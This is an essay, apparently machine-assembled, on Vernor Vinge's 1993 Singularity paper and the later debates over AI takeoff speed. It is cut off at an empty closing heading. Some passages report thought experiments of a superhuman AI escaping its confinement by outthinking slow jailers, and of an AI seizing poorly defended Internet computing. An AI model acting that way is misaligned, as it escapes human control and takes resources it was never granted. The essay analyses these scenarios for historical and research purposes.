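# Vernor Vinge's 1993 claim that the Singularity could arrive suddenly

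## What Vinge wrote about speed in 1993

Vernor Vinge used the term "technological singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and older models of the future stop working. Despite the word's use in mathematics, nothing has to become infinite. Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University, a computer scientist and a science fiction writer. His Hugo-winning books include *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *Rainbows End*, according to Reactor's *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011). He first published the idea in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

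The version that people still quote came ten years later, in Vinge's paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). The paper was for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. The organisers wanted speculative, far-off ideas. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), they picked keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two different fields, including Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The abstract of Vinge's paper predicts that humanity will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

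Vinge thought it fair to call this event a singularity and noted that the word had been used before. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress "approaching some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technical progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential and thought that without it there would only be a glut of riches. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In the passage Vinge quotes, Good doesn't say how fast the explosion would be, though he thought the machine would more probably than not be built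 within the twentieth century.

Later writers call the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman intelligence a takeoff. A soft takeoff lasts years or longer and has no sharp beginning or end. A hard takeoff happens too fast for people to respond. Neither term appears in Vinge's 1993 essay, but he used both in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, where he described a hard takeoff as taking perhaps less than 100 hours.

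### Four claims about time

Vinge made at least four separate claims about time in the essay, and he was more sure of some than others. The essay is often remembered as a single prediction of sudden change.

Vinge's best-known prediction from 1993 was that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He based this mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising the same thing for thirty years, Vinge gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This prediction is about when the change starts, so someone could accept it and still expect the change itself to take half a century.

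Vinge wrote that because the Singularity involves an "intellectual runaway", it will "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen ...". Even a five-year transition would easily satisfy this claim, because steam power and electricity each took decades to remake an economy.

Vinge writes that the precipitating event will "likely be unexpected", "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He considers surprise likely in general but only possible for the researchers. He imagines them protesting that all their previous models were "catatonic" and that they were only tweaking some parameters. This claim is about warning and doesn't settle the pace either, since an unexpected trigger could still set off a slow change.

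Vinge turns last to the aftermath, asking what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". He answers that he can offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind, and that "We will be in the Post-Human era." The question assumes that the old order will be gone by then. Although it is not strictly a forecast, it is the closest Vinge comes in the essay to giving a duration himself. The range runs from one day to two months, and a government that could do nothing in a day could at least hold meetings and pass a law in two months.

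In the essay's most vivid line about suddenness, Vinge writes that "it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Quotations tend to omit his condition that networking must first be widespread enough to reach "ubiquitous embedded systems", meaning the small computers inside everyday objects. With the words "may seem", Vinge describes how the event might look to people surrounded by connected devices and leaves open how long the underlying process had been running.

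### Where "a matter of hours" comes from

In a bracketed aside, Vinge notes that the novelist Greg Bear had imagined the big changes "happening in a matter of hours" in his fiction. Vinge makes his own claims in the surrounding sentences. He first writes that, from the human point of view, the change will throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He then writes that developments once expected in a million years, if ever, will likely happen in the next century. It would be hard to extract an estimate from a paragraph with such different timescales.

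Bear's story "Blood Music" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983, and he expanded it into a novel in 1985. Its thinking computers are living cells rather than machines. Hawley (2019) summarises the novel's plot in *Blood Music by Greg Bear*. A bioengineer named Vergil Ulam turns white blood cells into tiny autonomous computers, loses his job over it, and injects himself with the cells to smuggle them out of the building. Two weeks later he still has no laboratory where he can recover them. The first changes he notices are a craving for sweets and better eyesight. The cells later begin to speak inside his head, spread to other people through contact as slight as a handshake, and remake the United States.

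On that timetable, at least two weeks pass between the trigger and anything an outsider could notice, so "hours" can describe the last stage of the story at most. The plot does illustrate the claim about surprise rather well, since only one man knows what is happening during those weeks.

There are two versions of the text, and many readers will never have seen the sentence about Bear because only one version includes it. The copy that Vinge kept online and the one in NASA's proceedings agree on the passages discussed here. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version printed in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, leaves out the Bear sentence. It also has "suddenly awakened" where the original has "suddenly wakened", which explains why both wordings circulate. It drops the words "From the human point of view" before the blink of an eye, so the remark reads as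 a flat statement about the change instead of one about how people would experience it. Both versions include the month or two, or day or two.

### The argument for speed

Vinge based his expectation of speed on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, and selection tests a variation by letting a creature live or die with it. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can imagine what would happen and discard most of the possibilities, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Machines would run the same simulations much faster still. A machine could also work on designing a more intelligent machine, as in Good's loop, and Vinge saw no reason why successors would not follow "on a still-shorter time scale".

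The analogy makes a change of regime plausible, and such a change has happened at least once. But it gives only a relative speed and doesn't show how long the change would take. The rise of humankind was abrupt compared with natural selection, yet it took many thousands of years. The middle step also has a gap, because a simulation can replace a real-world trial only where the simulator already has the relevant facts right, and getting them right often means running an experiment or building the thing. The essay doesn't address how much of technical progress consists of thinking and how much consists of waiting for a factory or a test result.

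The last step can be checked with a little arithmetic, which is an illustration and not Vinge's. Suppose the first generation of machines takes a time T to build its successor, and every later generation takes a fraction r of the time the one before it took. If r is below 1, the total is

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

If r is one half, the whole series takes two years when the first step takes a year, and twenty hours when the first step takes ten hours. The acceleration is the same in both cases, but the durations differ by a factor of nearly nine hundred. If r is nine tenths and the first step takes a year, the series takes ten years, which is a soft takeoff.

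So "a still-shorter time scale" does not by itself imply a takeoff in hours. The total time depends on T, and Vinge gives no estimate of it. Anyone arguing for a takeoff in hours has to assume that the first round of redesign takes hours, which is most of what they need to show. Assuming a constant r also favors a fast takeoff, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If r rises to 1 and stays there, the steps stop getting shorter and the sum has no finite value. The formula also fits infinitely many generations into a finite time, which no physical process will do. The series has to end at some point, but Vinge's argument doesn't depend on it continuing forever.

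Raw speed of thought is a second route to a Singularity within hours. While arguing that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner would surely think of a way out over some years of their own time. To illustrate, again with figures that are not Vinge's, one hour outside would hold about 114 years of thinking at that ratio, and the prisoner's years of plotting would pass in a few minutes.

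Vinge calls a human-equivalent mind run at higher speed "weak superhumanity", and guesses that it would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind better in kind. To explain the difference, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed. Would "a thousand years of doggy living add up ..."? At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the mind would still be a dog's. Speed alone doesn't produce strong superhumanity, even if it seems suited to a takeoff in hours. Vinge thought that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering the strong kind.

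The two kinds may be connected. In an aside, Vinge allows that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be different, and a fast human-like mind could spend its 114 years on the rewiring. If rewiring needs only thought, a very short takeoff is conceivable, but it would also need the hardware. The essay describes a 1992 workshop at the Thinking Machines Corporation where the most optimistic participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. If speed simply scales with hardware, a mind running a million times faster than a person would have needed roughly a billion times the power of those machines. Other participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. In that case, Vinge wrote, computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of even ordinary human speed, and the Singularity might never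 come.

### A slow approach with a sudden end

Vinge expected visible signs in the years before the Singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, truly productive work would belong to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity", and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. Radical ideas would also spread faster. When Vinge began writing, ideas seemed to take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it felt more like eighteen months, though he admitted that his own imagination might be failing with age. If hardware performance began to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, he wrote, the Singularity was probably not coming.

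Vinge thought the easiest route was intelligence amplification (IA), which is also gradual. IA means reaching superhuman ability by connecting people more closely to computers and networks. He believed it was already under way, since a person with a PhD and a good workstation could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". He thought building on human minds should be easier than working out what they are and then constructing one. His suggested projects were modest, such as mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments, software for group work, and computer access that didn't tie people to one spot. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". In a later interview, 3:AM's *Time Will Tell*, he called the Internet path a plausible soft takeoff and said the other paths might be hard or soft.

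Vinge wrote that the Singularity would loom larger until the notion became commonplace, but that it might "still be a great surprise" when it happened. The essay offers more than one way to explain how both could be true. One is a comparison from physics, omitted from the magazine version, in which he likens the Singularity to "the shock in a compressible flow". A gas that speeds up smoothly can still form an abrupt front once it moves faster than sound.

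Vinge's remarks on software suggest a more practical reason the Singularity could arrive suddenly. He expected the programming to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware became "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". He draws no conclusion about speed from this, but one could infer that if software is the missing piece, the first program that works will already have plenty of computing power available. Years of visible hardware progress will not have shown when that program would arrive.

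The series T / (1 − r) shows the same effect. In the slow case, the first step takes one year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, for a total of two years. When the tenth generation exists, nine steps have passed and only about thirty-four hours remain. An observer who had followed the process since the first generation would have had nearly two years of notice, while one who started paying attention at the tenth would honestly report that everything changed within two days.

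The researchers themselves would presumably be following from the start, so none of this yet explains why they would be surprised. The best evidence on that is the symposium's closing panel, which NASA printed as a transcript. The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how a being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that it can't, if "design" means understanding the product as one understands a cabinet one has built. But large software projects were already moving to another method, in which people let their tools run, look over the partial solutions, and keep what works. The final creature "would not be understood by the critters that made it", and he added that parents are in the same position. Moravec reported something similar from robotics. Programmers in the 1970s had written vision programs by hand and adjusted a few knobs at the end. The best programs of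 1993 had several thousand knobs and an outer program that kept turning them until performance stopped improving.

The researchers who were "just tweaking some parameters" therefore had real counterparts in 1993. But people can fail to understand a system without being surprised by it. If they tune a program by its score and each version does a little better than the last, they will see that it is approaching the threshold, even if they don't know why. Vinge's scenario requires the earlier models to have been catatonic, with no partial successes to warn the researchers. The essay has a character state this premise but gives no argument for it.

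## How "hours" became Vinge's own figure, 1998 to 2010

In 1993, Vinge used "a matter of hours" to describe a transformation in Greg Bear's fiction. By 2008 he was using nearly the same words for a scenario of his own, but his critics had already attributed the figure to him.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to examine the idea properly. As he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment. For two weeks that September, anyone could then join the discussion on the email list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists.

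### More's "hours" and Vinge's reply

The philosopher Max More doubted the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that once greater-than-human intelligence existed, "everything will change within hours or days or, at most, a few weeks". More had just quoted the 1993 paper at length, but his quotation stops right before the sentence about Bear. Apart from "the blink of an eye", the shortest time in the quoted passage is "a day or two", so "hours" was More's own interpretation. Similarly, Vinge had asked what happens "a month or two" after the event, and Hanson, in his comment, turned this into change "in a month or two".

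More disputed the first assumption, arguing that a human-level mind running very fast would still have to conduct experiments and wait for the results, and would still have a human-sized imagination. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and had not built anything smarter. A fast machine might not do better, because people can already speed up research by dividing it among many minds. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

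The point about experiments is the strongest of these, because experiments cause a delay that faster thinking can't remove. The point about dividing up the work is weaker, because a thousand people can run a thousand experiments at once but can't follow one long chain of reasoning a thousand times faster than one person can.

More disputed the second assumption by arguing that a superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around the computers. Physical change would also take time, unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics came first. More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

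This objection is about how soon the world would change, not how soon a machine could become superhuman. A program might far surpass human ability over a weekend while factories and parliaments carried on as before. Vinge made claims about both, and his replies to other contributors partly answer the objection. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected resistance from the people left behind. Vinge replied that superhuman beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on anyone else's. He also told the transhumanist writer Anders Sandberg that new technologies would be so superior, and so easy to install, that even people with huge investments in older equipment would have to adopt them. Neither reply explains why these changes would take days instead of years.

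Vinge's direct reply to More included only two sentences on speed. He said he had already explained why he thought the transition would be "superfast", and added that a soft takeoff "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one". He repeated More's assumption in full, including the reference to hours, and did not dispute the wording.

The explanation Vinge meant was in his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had used "Verticality" to mean near-vertical technical progress. In that reply, Vinge repeated his 1993 analogy with evolution, again without giving a duration, and found it "plausible" that the speedup from computers would look vertical compared with human progress. That supports a weaker claim than "superfast", since a plausible outcome may not be the likely one.

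Vinge used "hard take-off" and "soft take-off" in these replies without saying how long either would last. Hanson, in his comment, put "soft take-off" in quotation marks and gave its length as "about a century", far longer than the "years" in Vinge's 2005 definition. Vinge did mention hours once, in what he called "a grim little story" about two countries racing to build military superintelligence. Each side spies on the other, and the race narrows "down to final hours where very big chances are taken". Those hours come at the end of a long contest, and neither country is surprised that the research exists.

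### Hanson's case against runaway growth

Hanson questioned the acceleration itself. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer whose job is to make himself 1 percent smarter. If the job stays equally hard as the engineer improves, each further 1 percent takes him a little less time, and his intelligence becomes infinite within a finite period.

If being 1 percent smarter means working 1 percent faster, then r is 1/1.01 and the total time, T / (1 − r), is 101 times as long as the first improvement takes. An engineer who needs a week for the first improvement would finish in about two years. To finish within 100 hours, the engineer would have to make the first improvement in about one hour.

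Hanson's main objection was that the job would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. In terms of the series, this means that r gradually rises toward 1. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable, but their design problems had also become harder, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not accelerated.

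The examples of students and workers are weak evidence about Vinge's claim, because those people were learning with the brains they already had, while Vinge was talking about a machine that could redesign its own. Moore's law is a closer comparison because, as another contributor, Damien Sullivan, pointed out, engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next. He saw why this would produce exponential growth, but not why the growth would become explosive. A defender of Vinge could reply that people were still doing the slow part of the work, and that the process would behave differently once they no longer did it.

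Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in output from a lasting change in its growth rate. Faster or smarter thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises total output once but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster from then on. If an economy that grows by 3 percent a year became 30 percent richer overnight, it would gain about nine years of growth at once and then go on growing by 3 percent a year.

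On September 7 he took the argument to the email list. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced Vinge's reasoning to the claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved. If economic growth is a fair measure of progress, this claim fits history badly. Growth had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, while the processors involved, human brains, ran no faster. Computers had then become vastly faster without much increase in growth. Even someone who accepted the claim would need to say how much faster progress gets when processors speed up before concluding that a takeoff could happen within a few years.

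The programmer Hal Finney answered the same day. He doubted that Vinge had such a simple relationship in mind and suggested a threshold below which computers are too weak to matter. The world's computers still had very little power compared with all its human brains, but if that power kept growing, machines would supply most of the combined total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems could grow by factors of thousands, then millions, then billions.

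A threshold explains why faster computers had not yet changed the growth rate, but Finney had no independent way to say where it was, so any amount of disappointing data could be put down to being below it. Hanson replied more concretely that even if total computing power was what counted, and it kept growing at its 1998 rate, it would double about every two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. It certainly isn't fast enough for a takeoff in hours, since at that rate computing power would grow by about 0.4 percent in 100 hours.

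Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would debate takeoff speed with Hanson at length a decade later, had a model in which the doubling time shrinks. Human-equivalent computers take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on to infinity. This is the same series with a first step of two years and r equal to one half, so all the doublings together take four years. Hanson objected that the number of people improving computer hardware had grown over the previous half century without any matching fall in the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that the model was only an illustration of positive feedback, and that a real takeoff would also involve better thinking and new technologies. He put the Singularity "somewhere between one hour and one year" after the first machine with superhuman scientific abilities, but said he had only an amateur's knowledge of the relevant hardware.

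### Vinge's odds in September 1998

Vinge joined the list discussion with a post that Hanson forwarded on September 16. In *Singularity*, he sorts the future into three cases for planning: no Singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. He then offered a ranking, which he called "really foolish" and dated September 15, with the time given to the second.

Vinge put a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning that superhuman intelligence arises from vast numbers of small networked processors, much like the embedded systems that seem to wake up in the 1993 paper. He put no Singularity at all second, because people never get beyond conventional software engineering and fail to manage complexity. IA tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its machines working as a single superorganism. Vinge expected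 Metaman to have a very gentle takeoff. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 conference had said that it happened centuries ago.

Vinge ranked the two extremes, a very abrupt change and no change, as more likely than the gentle paths in between, although he hoped for a soft takeoff. The ranking gives no probabilities, so even the first scenario could have odds well below one half. It also gives no durations, so "very hard" could mean an afternoon or a month.

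He had explained the second-place scenario in his reply to More, with a mock law he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that software's effectiveness can rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness then adds the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so a thousandfold improvement adds only about ten times that amount. Vinge didn't claim that the law was true, but he suggested a way to tell. If programmers went on building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to nondeterministic methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was probably on its way.

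Half an hour after forwarding the post, Hanson gave up. He had hoped that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, but now it seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast those changes would follow, but "he is not willing to elaborate on or defend them". That is a little harsh, since Vinge had offered the analogy with evolution as a reason. But he had not answered the objection that improvements get harder to find, and he did not explain in the exchange how to get from the analogy to a length of time.

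### From "less than 100 hours" to "a matter of hours"

In the notes for his September 2005 talk, Vinge put the length of a hard takeoff at "perhaps less than 100 hours" (about four days) and added that it would come "without obvious precursors". His example was Bear's "Blood Music". He was defining the term, not forecasting that such a takeoff would happen, although he did think the scenario deserved "plausibility -- even likelihood".

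The phrase about precursors seems to clash with the 1993 paper, which lists years of visible signs. The notes also include a comparison that helps reconcile them, in which Vinge likened the warning signs of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. People can know all winter that a slope is dangerous without knowing which hour it will give way.

He considered such an event a "Very Bad Thing", quite possibly beyond any rational planning. It might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or at the climax of an arms race. He thought banning research would be futile and preferred to encourage intelligence amplification (IA) in the open, so that researchers could keep up as events neared the runaway. He conceded that this might not slow the transition. At most, it might let some thoughtful people influence events as they happened, though they would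 have little time to do so in four days.

Listeners could get a firmer impression than the notes give. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, his summary of a 2007 talk by Vinge, Brand describes AIs soaring past human abilities "with shocking suddenness". Those are Brand's words, and the talk was about futures in which the Singularity doesn't happen.

Vinge first used the figure of hours fully as his own in *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a passage in which a research group tries variations on a general theory and one of its experiments "finally gets things right". Vinge wrote that the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". Apart from the "just", he had used the same phrase for Bear's story fifteen years earlier, which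 may be why people remember the claim as coming from the 1993 paper.

Vinge called a hard takeoff a "possibility". In the quoted passage, he wrote that it would probably be the result of intentional research. Gizmodo applied "probably" to the hard takeoff itself instead of its cause, and told its readers that the Singularity would "probably" be a hard takeoff. Vinge was more confident about the Singularity in general. In the version of the essay in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), he called it likely in the fairly near future and stood by his earlier statement that he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030.

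Elsewhere in the essay he implied that machines would pass through the human level quickly. He suggested answering "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as humans. Yet he also thought that if the Internet and its users together became superhuman, people might go on arguing about whether anything had happened, so the speed evidently depended on how superhuman intelligence arose. In the same issue, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event", and he expected machines to improve gradually from one generation to the next.

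### What the Slammer worm shows

In 2008, Vinge gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. The first was the rise of humans among the animals, which again gives only a relative speed. The second, the "known potential of rapid malcode", was new, and people can check it against measurements. His example was the Slammer worm.

On January 25, 2003, a small program called Slammer, or Sapphire, copied itself between computers running Microsoft database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its spread from traffic that reached monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, had doubled about every 37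 minutes.

Vinge was right about what this implies for human response. Many sites began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had already infected almost every machine it could. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, concluded that system administrators could not conceivably respond to a threat this fast, and that defenses would have to be automatic. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic still knocked out cash machines and led to canceled flights. So software can disrupt the physical world within minutes, but this doesn't show that it can build something new there as quickly, which is what More had in mind.

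The worm's growth also slowed almost at once. Starting from one copy, a population that doubled every 8.5 seconds would reach 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Slammer took several times as long, because it ran short of both targets and network capacity. The standard model for a worm of this kind is logistic:

dI/dt = K · I · (1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and K is the initial rate at which one copy finds victims. Growth is nearly exponential while I is small and stops as I approaches N, so copying can fill the available computers very quickly but can't spread beyond them.

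Slammer also spread quickly because it was small. It was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so a machine with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could in principle send more than 30,000 copies every second. A one-terabyte program, a size picked only for illustration, would take about 22 hours to send once over the same connection. A large artificial mind might still spread in hours or days, but for different reasons than Slammer spread in minutes.

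The more serious problem with the analogy is that Slammer never improved. Its author made two mistakes in the code that chose random addresses to attack, so many copies could never reach large parts of the Internet, and each new copy had the same mistakes. In July 2002, six months before the attack, a security researcher discovered the flaw that the worm exploited, and Microsoft released a fix before the worm appeared. People found the flaw and wrote the worm on a human timescale, and only the copying took minutes.

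An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which each design leads to a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and its mathematical analysis finds that this time plays a pivotal role in how any explosion would behave. Slammer completed a trip by finding another vulnerable machine and sending it a packet, whereas Good's machine would have to come up with an idea, build it and test it. The 2003 measurements of Slammer don't show how long that would take.

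Vinge's laboratory story partly avoids the problem, because the researchers finish the inventing before the hours begin. If their experiment produces a mind that is already far superhuman and can run on ordinary computers, the Slammer worm is fair evidence that it could spread everywhere within hours. But if the mind is only slightly better than a person, it would also have to become far superhuman within those hours, and Slammer isn't evidence that it could.

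### Decades of change in the 2010 talk

Two years later Vinge was using a longer timescale. In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk to an AI conference that July, Vinge (2010) kept the old window of 2005 to 2030 and described the developments he was watching as "not a trend, but an avalanche". He still considered the rise of humans the most recent comparable event, but he now thought the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a better match. The explosion took millions of years, and he wrote that the coming era "could see as much variety and change in decades".

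Vinge's figure in hours was for the passage to superhuman intelligence and its first effects, while the decades were for many kinds of mind to appear, along several paths that might all succeed. A hard takeoff along one of those paths could begin this longer period. Vinge neither repeated nor withdrew the figure in hours, but he did write that humans, with their near-term enhancements, were "in a position to keep up with early events, perhaps even influence them". That is hard to reconcile with a transition lasting less than 100 hours, and it suggests that he was at least considering a gentler takeoff.

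## Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on takeoff speed, 2007 to 2014

By 2010, people other than Vinge were making most of the arguments about takeoff speed. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, had commented on Vinge's idea in Hanson's 1998 discussion. The documents show some connection between their later arguments and his, but not enough to treat them as the same.

### Vinge's documented influence

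In his 1998 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he had learned how he would spend the rest of his life when he read *True Names*, Vinge's 1981 novella. He was already bolder than Vinge about speed, writing that once a self-improving program took off, the whole process could take "a fraction of a second". Vinge's nearest phrase was "the blink of an eye", which described how the change might look to people. Hanson (1998), in *Re*, a reply on the Extropians' email list, quoted Yudkowsky as saying that Vinge's paradigm was correct but "too abstract to be analyzed for correctness or flaws".

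Bostrom was less enthusiastic in his 1998 comment. He thought Vinge had treated near-vertical progress, superintelligence and an unpredictable future as one idea, and he doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if the other two came true. He wrote that making unpredictability part of the definition tended to create a "mental block".

Yudkowsky also associated Vinge with unpredictability in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he divided Singularity thinking into three schools. "Accelerating Change" holds that technology advances along smooth curves that people can extrapolate, and he listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its advocates. "Event Horizon" holds that nobody can foresee what a mind smarter than their own will do, and Vinge is the only advocate he named. "Intelligence Explosion" is Good's runaway loop, and he listed Good and himself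 as its advocates.

That simplifies the history, since Vinge's 1993 paper quotes Good and also describes a runaway, but it shows whom Yudkowsky credited with which idea. He also warned that the strong versions of the three views tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who thinks that nothing is predictable past the first superhuman mind cannot consistently predict how much will happen in the next hundred hours. Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report on the subject begins with Good's paragraph from 1965.

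Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote that the popularity of the singularity idea started with "Vernor Vinge's seminal essay". He then dropped the word because people had used it in too many senses and it had gained utopian associations. He thought Good might have been the first to state the essentials. Bostrom also compared progress to a train that would probably "swoosh right by" Humanville Station, which sounds a lot like Vinge's 2008 remark that computers would be as smart as humans "only briefly". But Good's argument already implies this, so the resemblance is poor evidence that Bostrom borrowed from Vinge.

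### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local jump

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a series of blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "foom" for short. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By "local" he meant that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around, and could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

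His main reason was that an AI could rewrite its own design. People have improved their tools and schools for thousands of years, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that found a better way to design minds could use it on itself and then look for the next improvement with a better mind. In the 2007 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky had compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

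The following numbers are not his, but they illustrate the comparison. Let m be the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If m is 0.999, the expected total from a single improvement is 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000, and then the process dies out. If m is 1.001, the expected total has no limit. A tiny gain in ability could therefore be the difference between a useful program and a runaway one. Vinge's 1993 paper gave no argument for why the researchers themselves might be surprised, and this is a plausible reason.

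It isn't yet a reason to expect takeoff to last only hours. At m = 1.001, the number of improvements in each round takes about 693 rounds to double. That is less than twelve minutes if a round takes one second, and nearly two years if it takes a day. Yudkowsky answered that progress would drop to the timescale of transistors instead of human neurons. That holds if a round is pure calculation, but not if it includes weeks of training a new program or the experiments that More had pointed to in 1998.

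Yudkowsky also thought that a few deep insights might make most of the difference between a weak AI and a powerful one, and that the powerful one might find spare hardware available. In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, he imagined an AI that "takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet" and then defends it against rivals. The Slammer worm had made such a takeover plausible. It is less clear whether one mind could think well while spread across thousands of ordinary computers with slow connections.

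### Hanson's reply

Hanson had opened the debate by asking his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson wrote that tools often help to improve one another, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

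He then offered a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team made great progress, and in 1968 Engelbart showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. According to Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected posts, Hanson thought that effective tools need not only key ideas but also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had merely missed a few key ideas, and doubted that even a trip forward in time to see modern tools would have helped him much.

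Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. This is a fair but partial answer. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but does little to help a person invent the next mouse. Engelbart's story is decent evidence against a small team taking over the world with a head start in tools, but much weaker evidence about a machine that does its own inventing. Hanson's remark about small insights is harder to dismiss, since a machine might also need thousands of them and would then have to find them alone and quickly.

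Hanson next listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks if information leaks or if competitors share standards or buy parts from one another. One early form of life seems to have wiped out every other, whereas the first farmers and industrialists had to share their gains much more widely. Hanson attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected the trend to continue.

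Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added recursivity and a few others, so he and Hanson largely agreed on which factors would decide the outcome. Hanson expected ability to consist of many separate pieces that rivals could copy or buy, which would prevent any single project from getting far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a few crucial pieces and a feedback loop that rivals couldn't match in time.

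Speed and locality are therefore hard to separate. Suppose one project is a month ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts three days, the rival has no time to respond. If it lasts three years, the rival goes through nearly the same process at nearly the same time, and may copy some of the leader's work. Leaks are a good reason to doubt that one project would win a slow takeoff, but they don't show that takeoff would be slow.

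### Rapid growth without a single winner

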